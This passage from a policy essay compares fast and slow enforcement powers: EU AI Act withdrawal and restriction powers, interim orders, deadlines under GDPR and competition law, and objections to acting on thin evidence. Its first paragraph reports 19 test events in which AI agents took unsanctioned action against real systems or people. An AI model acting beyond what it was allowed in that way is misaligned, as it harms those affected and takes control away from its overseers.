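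Near misses are another gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) describes a comparison of SB 53 with the AI Act that found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published an account of such warnings, covering 19 events in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people during its tests.

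### The AI Act's powers over models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. The Commission can also demand information, test the model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to its publication *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

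The European Commission's *Article 93* allows a request to restrict or withdraw a model "where necessary and appropriate", which is surprisingly open wording for the strongest power. A request to reduce risk is milder, but the same article allows it only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a risk to the whole EU. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* interprets the article as a response to a breach or a serious systemic risk, and calls withdrawal the most extreme case. A court would probably demand strong evidence before upholding a withdrawal request, because withdrawing a widely used model would affect millions of people and businesses.

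The Commission does not appear to have asked any provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Its AI Office prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which it has said will continue and may intensify, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A dialogue can fix a problem quickly if the company cooperates. But Article 93 sets no time limit for these talks, and Google's three offers in the Shopping case showed how long an attempt at agreement can last.

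National authorities have a separate power over AI systems, meaning the products built on models. If an authority finds that a risky system breaks the Act, it first gives the company up to 15 working days to correct or withdraw it. If the company does too little, the authority can provisionally restrict or prohibit the system in its own country, as the European Commission's *Article 79* summarises. Other countries then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system falls under one of the Act's outright bans. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) confirms that these bans include the new one on tools for making intimate images without consent. A national order against such a tool could therefore gain EU-wide support within weeks.

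Few other governments could do the same to a model. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models, including the EU, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were binding. Outside the EU, none required a model's developer to evaluate it. Most of the bodies set up to test models had no power to act on what they found.

### Would deadlines do more?

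Todino and Schou, who work at the law firm Jones Day, argue that the Commission should set deadlines for its ordinary investigations instead of relying on interim orders. An interim procedure can itself take several months, and frequent use would lower the standard of proof and weaken companies' right to defend themselves. A deadline would speed up every case and avoid these problems. They propose legally non-binding targets, similar to a system Italy already uses.

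Suppose an authority has 20 cases that would each take four years. A deadline that shortened every case by one year would save 240 months. An interim order after six months would save 42 months in one case, so the authority would need about six such orders to save as much time. The Commission has made two since 2004. For slow harm spread over many cases, deadlines could therefore reduce delay more than interim orders, provided that authorities meet them.

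The GDPR will soon provide a test of whether deadlines shorten the delay. Regulation 2025/2518 gives the lead authority 15 months to send other authorities a draft decision in a cross-border case, or up to 27 months if the case is exceptionally complex. Under a simpler procedure, the limit is 12 months. The rules apply to cases opened after 2 April 2027, according to Matheson's *GDPR Procedural Regulation*.

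Ireland took about 40 months to produce its draft in the Meta advertising case. The new limits would have allowed it 15 or 27 months, and the infringement decision would have taken 30 or 42 months instead of 55. Norway's urgent procedure would still have been several times faster.

Matheson points out that a decision remains valid if the authority misses the new deadlines, so they put little legal pressure on it. The rule is sensible, since otherwise a company could escape punishment by dragging the case out. EU merger control is stricter, because a merger counts as approved if the Commission misses its deadline. The companies normally cannot complete the deal until it is approved, so both sides have a reason to finish. A company under investigation for harmful conduct has less reason to, because it usually keeps earning money in the meantime.

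In its consultation on Regulation 1/2003, the Commission asked about a deadline for companies to offer commitments. Such a deadline might have shortened the 18 months it spent on Google's three offers. The consultation's options did not include deadlines for investigations, although some respondents raised them.

Only a power that works within days is fast enough for harm like Grok's 11-day surge. Neither a full investigation with a realistic deadline nor an interim order that took six months would have stopped it.

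### The case against faster powers

A power that works within days has to rest on thin evidence. The error-cost threshold implies that this can be justified when the daily harm is high, but most legal tests require an authority to meet a fixed level of proof and a fixed level of harm. Some American courts accept a weaker case if the balance of hardship tips sharply towards the applicant. Griffiths' proposal would move British law in the same direction.

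Critics also worry that a government could pressure the regulator into using the power to silence lawful speech. Requiring court approval reduces this danger but slows the process, as Ofcom's experience shows.

A temporary order also risks settling the matter for good. A start-up may drop a product instead of waiting years for a ruling, and the authority then has little reason to finish a case it has in effect won. Broadcom's case ended in commitments a year after the interim order, so the Commission never had to prove the infringement.

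Short expiry dates partly address this objection. A 14-day American restraining order can rest on little evidence because it soon lapses, and the applicant then has to meet the full test for an injunction. Italy's one-month limit on urgent orders by the president of its data protection authority works in a similar way. Two weeks may be enough for an authority to deal with a short burst of harm, but if the harm lasts longer, the authority has to return with better evidence.
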